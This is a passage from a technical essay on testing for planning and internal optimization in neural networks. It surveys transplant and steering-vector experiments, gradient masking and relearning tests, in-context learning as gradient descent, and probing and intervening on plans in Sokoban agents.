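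The network's moves were legal 99.4 percent of the time in Chess960 and 96.0 percent in Horde, although nothing prevented it from making illegal ones. Its strategy suffered more than its ability to follow the rules. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it finished third out of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. Its expected share of the points against one of them, Stockfish at level 2, fell from about two-thirds to one-third, as calculated from their ratings. Stockfish searches in the same way in both games, so the network probably owed part of its strength to familiar arrangements of pieces. These results don't show whether the network searches, because a search that relies on poor evaluations of unfamiliar positions would also do badly.

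In Horde the network came last. It won 31 of its 250 games as White and, going by the table of individual results, 45 as Black. (The text gives 76 for Black, which appears to be the total for both colours.)

This failure is weak evidence against planning, because the network's input describes the board but not the goal. Ordinary Stockfish, which does search, cannot play Horde either, since its goal is checkmate and White has no king, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use a special version as the opponent. Before treating failure on a new goal as evidence against planning, a tester should check that the component's input was enough to identify the goal and that a known planner with the same information passes.

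Another way to test a component alone is to give it extra time to compute. "A full test of one agent that plans in Sokoban" describes an example.

### Transplanting the component

In a transplant, the suspected component is the *donor* and its new system is the *host*. Even a host that shows no sign of planning may already be able to plan and need only a small change to start.

Language models show how small the push can be. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. A *reasoning model* has had further training to work through a problem in writing before answering. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, combined each of several base models with signals from its reasoning counterpart:

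1. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's written work into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step, according to its activations.
2. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to take that kind of step when they add it to the model's activations.
3. They let the base model write the answer while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two favoured different next tokens, they used the reasoning model's activations to select a category and added its vector to the base model.

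They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the signals closed:

recovery = (combination − base model) / (reasoning model − base model).

Four pairs had a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, and the largest of these pairs had 32 billion parameters. On a set of school mathematics problems, its base model scored 69.5 percent, its reasoning model 97.2 percent and the combination 95.5 percent, so the combination recovered about 94 percent of the gap between the two models. On harder problems, it recovered about 60 percent. The average recovery over the four pairs and three sets of problems was 76 percent, although the vectors affected only about 5 to 12 percent of the tokens.

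The choice of vectors mattered. In two pairs examined more closely, the full method closed about 77 percent of the gap. Selecting the categories at random reduced this to 20 to 28 percent, and with random vectors, both models did worse than the base model alone.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that these base models already had most of the necessary skills, and that reinforcement learning mainly taught them when to use each one. They argue that so few signals carry too little information to supply the answers. However, 50 choices among ten categories can carry about 166 bits, far more than a numerical answer requires. Their conclusion is still plausible, because it is hard to see how a base model could decode an answer from those choices.

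The result depends on the kind of training. For reasoning models that had learned by imitating another model's solutions, recovery averaged only 11 percent. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that imitation taught these models new skills, but acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right vectors.

Even a constant signal can have a large effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that training a single vector at one layer of a model produced a substantial fraction of the improvement from full training, for many choices of layer. The vectors often kept some of their effect in closely related models. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), adding a vector extracted from a base model to the related reasoning model made the reasoning model backtrack, meaning that it abandoned a line of thought and tried another. The same vector did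 not make the base model backtrack. To a tester who treated the vector as a component moved between models, the base model would have seemed to supply an ability that it did not show itself.

These studies suggest that, as a control before any transplant, a tester should train a small vector or a few extra parameters in the host on the planning task, without the donor. If the host begins to plan, it is unsuitable. If it does not, it is less likely to have a hidden ability to plan, although the training may have missed one.

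### A trait that only the donor has

Biologists solved the same problem in experiments on the daily rhythm of hamsters. A small brain region, the suprachiasmatic nucleus, acts as the main clock. According to *Light and Cognition*, animals lose their daily rhythm when researchers destroy this region, and a transplant of the same tissue from a fetus restores it. The restored rhythm alone could mean that the graft just revived another clock in the host.

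Hamsters with a mutation called *tau* made it possible to rule out that the transplant had revived the host's own clock. *Clocks for all seasons* reports that these mutants have a 20-hour cycle of activity instead of a 24-hour one. When researchers transplanted tissue from them into normal hamsters whose own clock they had destroyed, the hosts' rhythm returned with the donors' short period, according to *Time-Restricted G-Protein Signaling Pathways via GPR176, Gz, and RGS16 Set the Pace*. A revived host clock should have run at about 24 hours.

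*Non-visual opsins and their role in circadian photoentrainment* adds that a graft can restore some of the rhythm even when enclosed in a capsule that only dissolved substances can pass through, so it can influence behaviour without growing new connections to the host's brain. A transplanted network component, however, needs some connection to its new network, and if the tester trains that connection, the connection can do part of the component's task itself, as stitches can ("Stitching a component into another network").

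Testing a network requires a trait as specific as the 20-hour cycle, but a trait that affects only the donor's predictions cannot show whether the donor or the host plans. Suppose the donor learned in mazes where passing a red door takes three steps, while the host learned only with doors that take one. One route has six ordinary steps and a red door, and another has eight ordinary steps. The donor estimates 9 steps for the first route and 8 for the second, while the host estimates 7 and 8. If the combined system takes the second route, the donor has influenced the choice. But the donor's assigned job is to predict, and a hidden planner in the host would make the same choice if it used the donor's predictions.

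The trait has to concern the choice itself, such as consistently going left when two routes are equally long. Suppose the host goes left in 50 percent of such mazes on its own, 88 percent with a donor that prefers left, and 15 percent with a donor that prefers right. The tester should also check that the preference disappears when one route is shorter, since a donor that always outputs "left" would produce the same figures. If the preference does disappear, and the mazes are unfamiliar, the results would be good evidence that the donor compares the routes. A trait the component already has is best, because training a new one into it might also teach it to plan.

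As with stitching, if a transplanted component fails to plan in a new host, that is evidence against planning only if a known planner works in the same host with the same kind of connection. Even then, the component may have failed because it depends on signals that the new host does not provide.

### Reserving a part for the capability

The remaining approach is to remove the part where the capability belongs and examine what is left. In most systems, the tester can switch off the planner, as with Leela. But a capability may have spread through a single network, leaving no obvious part to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) develops *selective gradient masking*, which reserves some of a network's parameters for one kind of knowledge during training so that engineers can later delete that knowledge.

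Their first network, with 64 million parameters, learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, and the aim was to remove the Spanish. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons for it. The training rule depended on how they had labelled a text:

| Label | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Spanish | The text changes only the reserved parameters |
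| English | The network has to manage with the reserved parameters set to zero, and the text changes only the others |
| No label | Training proceeds normally and can change all parameters |

After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero permanently. The danger lies in Spanish text without a label, which can teach Spanish to the rest of the network. To measure how much gets through, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the English stories plus different amounts of Spanish. They then found the amount that gave an ordinary network the same prediction error on Spanish as the masked network had after the deletion. Their measure is

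leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training / unlabelled Spanish tokens in masked training.

In one case, the masked network had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and retained as much Spanish as an ordinary network learns from 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was 0.965/144 ≈ 0.007. If engineers only filter out the labelled text, the leakage is 1 by definition, because the network trains normally on every token they miss.

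Leakage fell steadily as the networks grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In the largest, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40 percent of the Spanish had no label. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to a self-reinforcing process in which unlabelled Spanish text mainly changes the reserved parameters once they contain some Spanish. They trained larger networks on more text and kept the number of reserved heads and neurons per layer the same, so size was not the only difference. All of these networks are tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

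These experiments concern knowledge rather than planning. Spanish text is easy to label, and a network doesn't need Spanish to process English. To reserve parameters for planning, engineers would have to label the examples that require it, and the remaining parameters might need the same models of walls and routes to make predictions. The measure could be easier to apply to planning. A tester could count how many maze examples an ordinary network needs before it plans as well as the component does with its planner removed.

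### Relearning speed

A component that fails after a removal may have lost the capability or only stopped showing it. Retraining can help distinguish these cases, because a network usually recovers a suppressed capability faster than it learns a new one.

To test this, Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter network trained on Wikipedia. They then retrained it on a mixture of biology and other articles until its error on biology matched that of a network trained normally on everything. They did the same with a network that had learned biology and then been made to unlearn it with RMU, a standard unlearning method. Two other networks had trained on filtered data, one with a weak filter that removed biology articles and one with a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

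| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
| Weak data filter | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Strict data filter | 92 million |

Masking removed the knowledge more thoroughly than RMU did. The masked network took about as long to learn biology again as the filtered networks, which had learned little of it in the first place, took to learn it.

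Slow relearning can also result from general damage. The masked network was slightly worse than the filtered ones on other topics, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtered networks whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance. The masked network again took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. But its error fell faster at the beginning, which suggests that some of its knowledge of biology had only been hidden.

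When a tester retrains a component to look for planning, success alone doesn't show that the component could already plan, because almost any sufficiently large network will learn to solve mazes with enough examples. The tester needs a *from-scratch control*, a network of the same design that starts from random parameters and trains on the same examples with the same settings. Even this comparison is biased toward finding planning, because a predictor that has learned how walls work will learn to plan faster than a random network, even if it could not plan before. The copy trained on a player who moves at random serves the same purpose as the filtered networks, since it has learned about mazes but has had little reason to learn planning.

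The numbers below are invented. Each network trains until it chooses the right turn in 80 percent of unfamiliar mazes.

| Starting network | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Random parameters | 60,000 |
| Copy trained on a player who moves at random | 20,000 |
| Component under test, with the planner removed | 3,000 |
| Known planner, after training that suppressed its planning | 2,000 |

With these results, the component's advantage over the copy would suggest that the component already contained much of what planning requires. If the copy also needed about 3,000 examples, general knowledge of mazes would be enough to explain how quickly the component learned. The tester should repeat each run with several random orders of the examples. They should also try several learning rates for every network, because a poor learning rate for the controls could produce the same difference.

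## Testing for an optimization algorithm inside a network

A component can optimize without planning, as a predictor does when it fits a curve to its recent inputs. The best-studied claim of this kind concerns *in-context learning*, a transformer's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Several research groups have argued that transformers do this by running gradient descent, the method engineers use to train networks, within their activations.

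Most of the experiments use linear regression. Each prompt contains inputs *x* with their answers *y* = *w* · *x*, followed by a new input whose answer the network must predict. The hidden weights *w* change from prompt to prompt. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) showed that a transformer can learn to predict these answers nearly as well as least squares, the standard method, which chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. With 20 hidden weights, least squares makes no error after 20 examples, while the transformer's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Because the weights were new in every prompt, the network must have learned some procedure for estimating them, but its accuracy does not show which one.

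### One gradient step in one attention layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out parameters that make a single attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent. They used *linear* self-attention, which omits the softmax that normally turns attention scores into proportions. For *N* examples and an estimate *W* of the hidden weights, a step with learning rate η changes the estimate by

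Δ*W* = −(η/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*Wx*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y*<sub>*i*</sub>) *x*<sub>*i*</sub>.

An attention layer compares the token it is updating with every example, then sums the examples' contributions, weighted by those comparisons. In the construction, each token holds an *x* and a *y*. The comparison is the dot product of the two tokens' *x* entries, each example contributes its error *Wx*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, and a fixed factor η/*N* scales the sum. The layer therefore adds −Δ*W* · *x* to the *y* entry of every token.

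Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input 3, so the hidden weight is 2 and the correct answer is 6. Starting from *W* = 0 with η = 0.2, one gradient step gives Δ*W* = 0.1 · (2 · 1 + 4 · 2) = 1, and the new prediction is 3. The attention and output layers produce the same prediction without storing *W*. The attention layer multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives 3 and 6, and computes −0.1 · (3 · 2 + 6 · 4) = −3. The output layer then reverses the sign to give 3.

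The layer also subtracts from each example's answer the part that the new estimate already explains. A second identical layer can therefore take the second step:

| Token | *x* | *y* at the start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second example | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| New input | 3 | 0 | −3 | −4.5 |

The prediction is now 4.5, the same as after two ordinary gradient steps.

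A single layer that starts from *W* = 0 can also be described as adding up the known answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new input. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that involves no search. They consider this description too limited for deeper networks, where successive layers refine the answers. A tester who finds only one such layer has little reason to call it an optimizer.

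### Whether training finds the construction

To test whether training leads to these parameters, the researchers trained a linear attention layer on regression tasks with ten examples and ten hidden weights. They then compared its predictions on 10,000 new tasks with those of the constructed layer. They also compared the layers' *sensitivities*, which measure how much the prediction changes with each part of the new input. In a linear model the sensitivities are the fitted weights, so this comparison covers the whole fitted model. The two layers agreed almost perfectly.

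Different algorithms could still agree this well, so the researchers made three further comparisons:

- *Parameters*: after a correction for scale, they averaged the trained parameters with the constructed ones, and the error did not change.
- *Unfamiliar tasks*: they made the inputs or the hidden weights larger than in training, and the errors of both layers grew alike.
- *Repetition*: they applied each layer 50 times, although training had used it only once. With the updates scaled down by a factor of 0.75, both errors fell at the same rate.

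For one linear layer, this is strong evidence. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) summarizes a proof that training such a layer on random regression tasks leads to *preconditioned* gradient descent, which adjusts the step size separately for different directions.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. The researchers described them with a variant called GD++, in which each layer also changes the inputs:

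*x* ← (*I* − γ*XX*<sup>T</sup>) *x*.

Here *X* contains all the example inputs and *I* leaves *x* unchanged. The change shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which makes later steps more effective. GD++ closely matched a five-layer network when each layer had its own η and γ. However, averaging the parameters now increased the error, so the evidence for the match is mainly behavioural. The match was also worse with ordinary softmax attention.

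Von Oswald and colleagues called the trained networks *mesa-optimizers*. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimization* in 2019 for cases where training, itself an optimization process, produces a network that runs a second optimization process. Here, training changes the parameters to reduce the error over many prompts, and the second process changes activations to fit the examples in a single prompt. The second process only fits those examples and does not plan, unlike the Sokoban agent that researchers have also described as a mesa-optimizer ("A full test of one agent that plans in Sokoban").

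### Reading the intermediate solutions

In a second study, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained networks to predict the next observation in a sequence, which is closer to how language models learn. In the simplest sequences, each observation was a linear function of the one before, and the function differed between sequences. To learn this function by regression, a network must first pair each observation with the previous one. A probe on the first layer could recover the previous observation almost perfectly, which is consistent with this pairing.

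The researchers then used linear probes to look for two quantities in the later layers. One was the next observation. The other was the current observation *s* after a correction for how unevenly the earlier ones, *S*, were spread:

(*SS*<sup>T</sup> + *I*/λ)<sup>−1</sup> *s*.

In their proposed algorithm, each successive layer approximates this second quantity more closely, until one gradient step gives nearly the least-squares answer. Both quantities became easier to read in deeper layers and with more context.

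The probe for the next observation is weak evidence for the proposed algorithm, because any network that gradually improves its forecast would give the same result. The corrected observation is more specific to that algorithm, but other ways of solving the regression could also produce it. Both probes need the usual baselines, because a tester can compute both quantities, at least approximately, from the input.

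The researchers also compared the proposed algorithm's accuracy with that of the networks. They tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the networks, which makes the comparison more convincing. After three and seven steps, the algorithm had almost the same errors as networks with three and seven attention layers. In a deep network with linear attention, they could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with an expression with only 16, with almost no loss in performance. But they could not connect this expression exactly to the proposed algorithm.

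### Rival algorithms

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that another algorithm fits better. The iterative Newton method estimates the inverse of *S*, which for a single hidden weight is just the sum of the squared inputs. It repeats

*M* ← 2*M* − *SM*<sup>2</sup>,

and its estimate of the hidden weight is *M* times the sum of all *x*<sub>*i*</sub>*y*<sub>*i*</sub>. In the example above, *S* = 1 + 4 = 5 and the other sum is 10. Starting from *M* = 0.1, the predictions for the new input are:

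| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| Fourth | 5.625 | 5.977 |

A tester could not distinguish Newton's method from gradient descent by comparing only their first two estimates. After that, Newton's method converges faster, and gradient descent needs eight steps to match Newton's fourth estimate.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention on problems with 20 hidden weights. They fitted a separate output layer to each of its layers to obtain intermediate predictions, then found how many steps of Newton's method and of gradient descent produced errors most similar to those of each layer's predictions. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three Newton steps. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much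 progress as hundreds of these steps.

Fu and colleagues also used prompts whose inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. On these prompts, gradient descent needed 2,000 steps, while the transformer still performed like 21 steps of Newton's method. This is good evidence that the transformer does not run one plain gradient step per layer. But BFGS, another fast method, matched the layers in the same regular way, so they claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, one that accounts for how the slope of the error changes.

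Part of the disagreement is about what to call the algorithm, though the update rule itself is more informative to a tester than its name. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained linear transformers to fill in missing blocks of matrices, a task that includes regression. They simplified the trained parameters until an explicit update rule remained. This rule reproduced the network's activations layer by layer, with an average squared difference below 0.0006. It is the same rule as GD++, but Lutz and colleagues consider it closer to Newton's method because it gradually evens out the spread of the inputs. They also object to calling it gradient descent, because gradient descent adjusts an estimate of the regression weights and nothing in the network's training indicates that such weights exist.

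A third possibility is that the network uses a direct formula for least squares instead of optimizing. In the example, the formula gives 10/5 = 2. Linear attention lacks the division this requires, but many transformers include layer normalization, which divides activations by a measure of their size. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer with linear attention that approximates the direct solution. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a construction for masked linear attention. A network that used the formula would produce the same answer as a converged optimizer without stepping through candidate solutions.

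### Where the algorithms stop matching

A network can also match an algorithm on typical prompts but differ greatly from it elsewhere. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained standard transformers with up to 64 layers on regression problems that have an exact solution. The squared error stopped improving at around 10<sup>−8</sup>, while gradient descent can reach an error almost a million times smaller. A network might still be implementing an algorithm imprecisely. This is more plausible because Liu and colleagues prove that one softmax attention head cannot multiply exactly.

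The result of their second test is harder to explain that way. They multiplied the answers in the prompts by ten. Gradient descent starting from zero would then make all its estimates ten times as large, so its squared error should grow by a factor of 100 at most. The transformer's error grew by a factor of 10<sup>8</sup>. Newton's method and the direct formula scale the same way, so the result is evidence against all three as exact descriptions of this network outside its training range.

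*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) instead searched for misleading prompts by altering their examples to force a chosen wrong prediction. When the alterations targeted a transformer, least squares gave very different predictions on the same prompts. The disagreement grew as the chosen prediction became more extreme.

### Pretrained language models

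In these experiments, researchers trained networks on the kind of problem they then studied. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the claim that some transformer parameters implement gradient descent from the claim that ordinary training on text produces such parameters. The constructions support only the first, weaker claim.

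To test the stronger one, they used the language model LLaMA-7B on tasks such as sorting news articles by topic. They either put a few labelled examples in the prompt or trained the model on the same examples by gradient descent and left them out of the prompt. A gradient step on a whole set of examples does not depend on their order, but the prompted model's output changed considerably when the researchers reordered the examples. The prompted model was also more sensitive to order than versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time. The ten most probable tokens overlapped less between the prompted and retrained models than between two prompts with the examples in different orders.

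This is good evidence that prompting does not have the same effect as retraining the model, but weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small model hidden in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate that case by retraining only selected parameters in one layer, but they acknowledge they could not search for the right ones.

They also objected that the 2022 construction would require more than 99.99 percent of the entries in some of LLaMA's matrices to be zero, far more than they found. This argument is less persuasive, because the matrices for the same computation contain few zeros if the network represents its inputs in rotated directions. Their more serious objection is that the factor η/*N* depends on the number of examples, and the construction does not explain how a language model would adjust it.

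### What a construction can establish

Researchers can construct transformers that implement many algorithms. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) does so for least squares, ridge regression (which also penalizes large weights), and other standard methods. If each construction counted as evidence that trained transformers use that algorithm, the constructions together would support incompatible conclusions.

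Some mathematical equivalences are weaker still. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that text in a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block as a certain change to the block's weights. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) gives the formula. If *a* is the attention output without the text, δ is the change the text causes and *W* is the next weight matrix, the equivalent change is

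Δ*W* = *W*δ*a*<sup>T</sup> / ‖*a*‖<sup>2</sup>.

With *W* = 3, *a* = 2 and δ = 1, Δ*W* is 1.5, and (3 + 1.5) · 2 = 3 · (2 + 1) = 9. This equality is simple algebra and holds even for random parameters, and Δ*W* differs for every token. The equality therefore cannot show that training has produced an optimizer.

As of 2026, the claim is well supported for small networks with linear attention, where researchers can read an iterative update rule from the parameters. The evidence suggests that softmax transformers trained on regression use some fast approximate method that becomes unreliable outside the training range. No one has shown whether pretrained language models run gradient descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that in-context learning is algorithmic but that the training data shape the algorithm.

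### Evidence that would identify the algorithm

A tester should first list the algorithms the network might be using, including a direct formula and a rule that only works on familiar inputs, then choose prompts on which they disagree. Unevenly spread inputs distinguish plain gradient descent from Newton's method, and problems with larger answers than those in training can expose a rule that only works within the training range. Changing the order of the examples distinguishes methods that process them together from some that process them one by one.

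The tester can then derive what each algorithm should compute at every layer and check whether those values appear in the right order. The strongest check is to change one of the values. In the two-example prompt, both gradient descent and Newton's method have the estimate *W* = 1 after the first layer and predict 4.5 after the second. Suppose the tester changes the activations to represent *W* = 1.6. A gradient step should then produce a prediction of 5.4, and a Newton step 5.76. If the prediction stays at 4.5, the network does not use the values that the tester changed.

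The expected result also depends on how the network implements the algorithm. In the 2022 construction, representing *W* = 1.6 means changing the examples' remaining answers to 0.4 and 0.8 and the new input's entry to −4.8. If the tester changes only the new input's entry, the next layer still adds the old correction of 1.5, and the prediction becomes 6.3, which overshoots the correct answer. A tester who expected any optimizer to correct the error would wrongly conclude that the network didn't contain one.

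In a network without a known construction, the tester first has to find the intermediate estimate. An unrestricted learned map does not help, because it can match almost any algorithm ("Swapping activations to see whether a plan is used"). Even a linear probe may pick the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that ordinary regression probes tend to pick directions along which the activations barely vary. The probes predicted a quantity accurately, but changing the activations along those directions had no effect on a toy transformer or on Llama-2-7B. Ridge probes worked when the researchers chose the penalty strength by measuring the intervention's effect. A tester using this method should choose the penalty on one set of prompts and test the algorithm's predictions on another.

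Testing for an optimization algorithm requires a network that is known to optimize, just as testing for planning requires a known planner. *MesaNet* (2025) describes a candidate whose layers are designed to solve a least-squares problem.

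## A full test of one agent that plans in Sokoban

The most thorough evidence of planning inside a trained network comes from agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Bush and colleagues read plans out of one agent, tracked how they formed, and replaced them with others. Another team then traced much of the planning process in the parameters of a second agent with the same design.

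### The game and the agent

A Sokoban board is an 8 by 8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player has to get every box onto a target. The player pushes a box one square by walking into it and cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

The agent learned from rewards through *model-free* reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure. Its design, DRC, comes from a 2019 DeepMind study. Three recurrent layers run in sequence, and the whole stack runs three times before each move. Each run of the stack is a *tick*. Every layer stores 32 activations for each square of the board and carries them over to the next move. After training on 250 million transitions (single moves with their results), the agent solved 97.3 percent of unseen levels.

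### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan as a map. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe was linear and received only the square's 32 activations, so it had 32 · 5 = 160 parameters.

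Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, the researchers used the F1 score instead of accuracy. It combines precision *P* (the share of the probe's "left" answers that are right) with recall *R* (the share of true "left" squares it finds):

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

The table gives F1 averaged over the five answers, for the agent's second layer. The baseline is a probe on the raw board.

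| What the probe predicts | What it receives | Agent's activations | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | One square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next approach | 3 by 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next box push | One square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next box push | 3 by 3 squares | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is too easy to beat because its input shows whether a square contains a box but nothing about the surroundings. The agent's activations for that square can contain information from the whole board. The larger patch is a fairer comparison, and the agent's activations still do much better.

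Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of actions, such as "left in three moves". The probes had 10,240 parameters and took all of a layer's activations as input, yet they did only slightly better than the baseline. A tester who had tried only these action labels would have found little sign of a plan.

### Routes that grow, fail and change

The researchers applied the box probe to every square after each tick, which let them draw the agent's current plan as arrows on the board. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, until they met.

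The agent dropped some of the routes it had planned. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the player off from another box and its target. Within a few ticks, it switched to a longer route. In other levels, the agent planned to push two boxes to the same target, then chose a different target for one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during play, the agent found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent took the shortcut in some levels and kept to the longer route in others.

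These observations suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are selected examples from handmade levels. A simple rule that erases arrows near walls could also make a blocked route disappear, even if the agent never estimates how good the route is.

### Writing a different plan into the agent

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solved by the short route. The routes were for the player in "agent-shortcut" levels and for one box in "box-shortcut" levels. The researchers added a probe's weights for "never" to the agent's activations at squares along the short route, and its weights for a direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

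The table shows success rates in percent, with the standard deviation over five sets of vectors.

| Layer | Agent-shortcut, probe | Agent-shortcut, random | Box-shortcut, probe | Box-shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

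The random vectors varied greatly in how often they worked. In layer 3, their five agent-shortcut rates had a mean of 27.8 percent and a standard deviation of 37.9. Since no rate can be negative, at least one vector must have rerouted the agent more than 66 percent of the time, perhaps because anything that disrupts the short route leaves only the long one. The box-shortcut result in layer 3 is more convincing, because random vectors rarely worked there. Anyone repeating the experiment should use many more than five random vectors and report both the best result and the average. The 200 levels of each type are also less varied than their number suggests, because they are rotations and reflections of 25 designs.

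In another 200 levels, the obvious first push blocked a corridor that the agent needed later. The agent solved none of them unaided, but writing in part of the right plan let it solve levels it had failed. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, writing in the player's path worked very well, while writing in the box's path did no better than random vectors. A tester who tried only the box's path in layer 2 would have wrongly concluded that the agent did not use its plan.

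*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test, which the researchers ran on their own DRC agent after training it for about 2 billion steps. They used difficult levels from a standard collection and tried to change one direction at a time. The box moved as intended in 49.3 percent of cases, and the agent in only 7.1 percent. When they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, the figures rose to 82.5 and 20.7 percent.

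The agent may still be following its plan despite the lower figures, because an agent that keeps correcting its plan will make this kind of test look less successful. This agent often resisted changes that would have left a box stuck, and it usually returned to a better route when the researchers stopped intervening. The researchers had also edited only one square, so the activations for the other squares still encoded the old plan.

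### Extra time to think

A recurrent network can keep computing while the game state stays the same. Bush and colleagues held their agent in place for the first five moves of each level, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. Over those ticks, the plan they decoded predicted the agent's later actions steadily better.

Another test varied how far ahead the agent had to look. In these levels, the player starts beside a box that is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. The corridor leads to a second box and target, and pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the way to them. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra computation when the corridor was 2 squares long, one extra move's worth for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. One would expect this if a route grows backward from the far end and has to reach the entrance before it can affect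 the first push.

The agents also learned to give themselves more time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walked in circles before touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. When it began to circle, its plans had an F1 of 51 percent, compared with 68 percent at similar moments in other games, and they improved faster while it circled. Making it pause six times at the start eliminated about 75 percent of the early circling and raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 4.7 percent.

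The agent began to benefit from extra time as its plans emerged during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million transitions for the first 50 million. The copies with the most readable plans also gained the most from five pauses. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together early in training.

Testing for planning by giving an agent extra time can produce both false positives and false negatives. Any calculation that refines its answer gradually may benefit from the time, even if it does not plan. A network without memory between moves cannot benefit, and Taufeeque and colleagues trained one on Sokoban. It worked out its plan afresh in a single pass at each move, so pausing the game made no difference, but a probe read its future box pushes with an F1 of 84.5 percent, close to the 86.4 percent for their DRC agent.

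### The mechanism

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the same DRC agent's parameters in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The agent's three layers contain 96 *channels*, each a map of the board with one activation per square. The researchers inspected all 96 and found 59 that encode future paths. In a channel for "box right", for example, a high activation on a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the agent can store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times.

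To check these labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute it from the current board. The number of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5 percent when they did it to the other 37. Because the path group was larger, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, and the number still fell by 41.3 percent. Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's next action in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for the earlier box probe. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed it in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for the corresponding probe. The researchers think the probes had also picked up channels that only correlate with the plan.

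The parameters that connect these channels show how a route forms:

1. Boxes, targets and the player each activate a few neighbouring squares in the path channels.
2. Small grids of weights, called *kernels*, copy an activation to the next square in the channel's direction. Some extend a route forward from a box and others extend it backward from a target. Weaker kernels let a route turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels pass these back along the route, which weakens it and lets an alternative grow.
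4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

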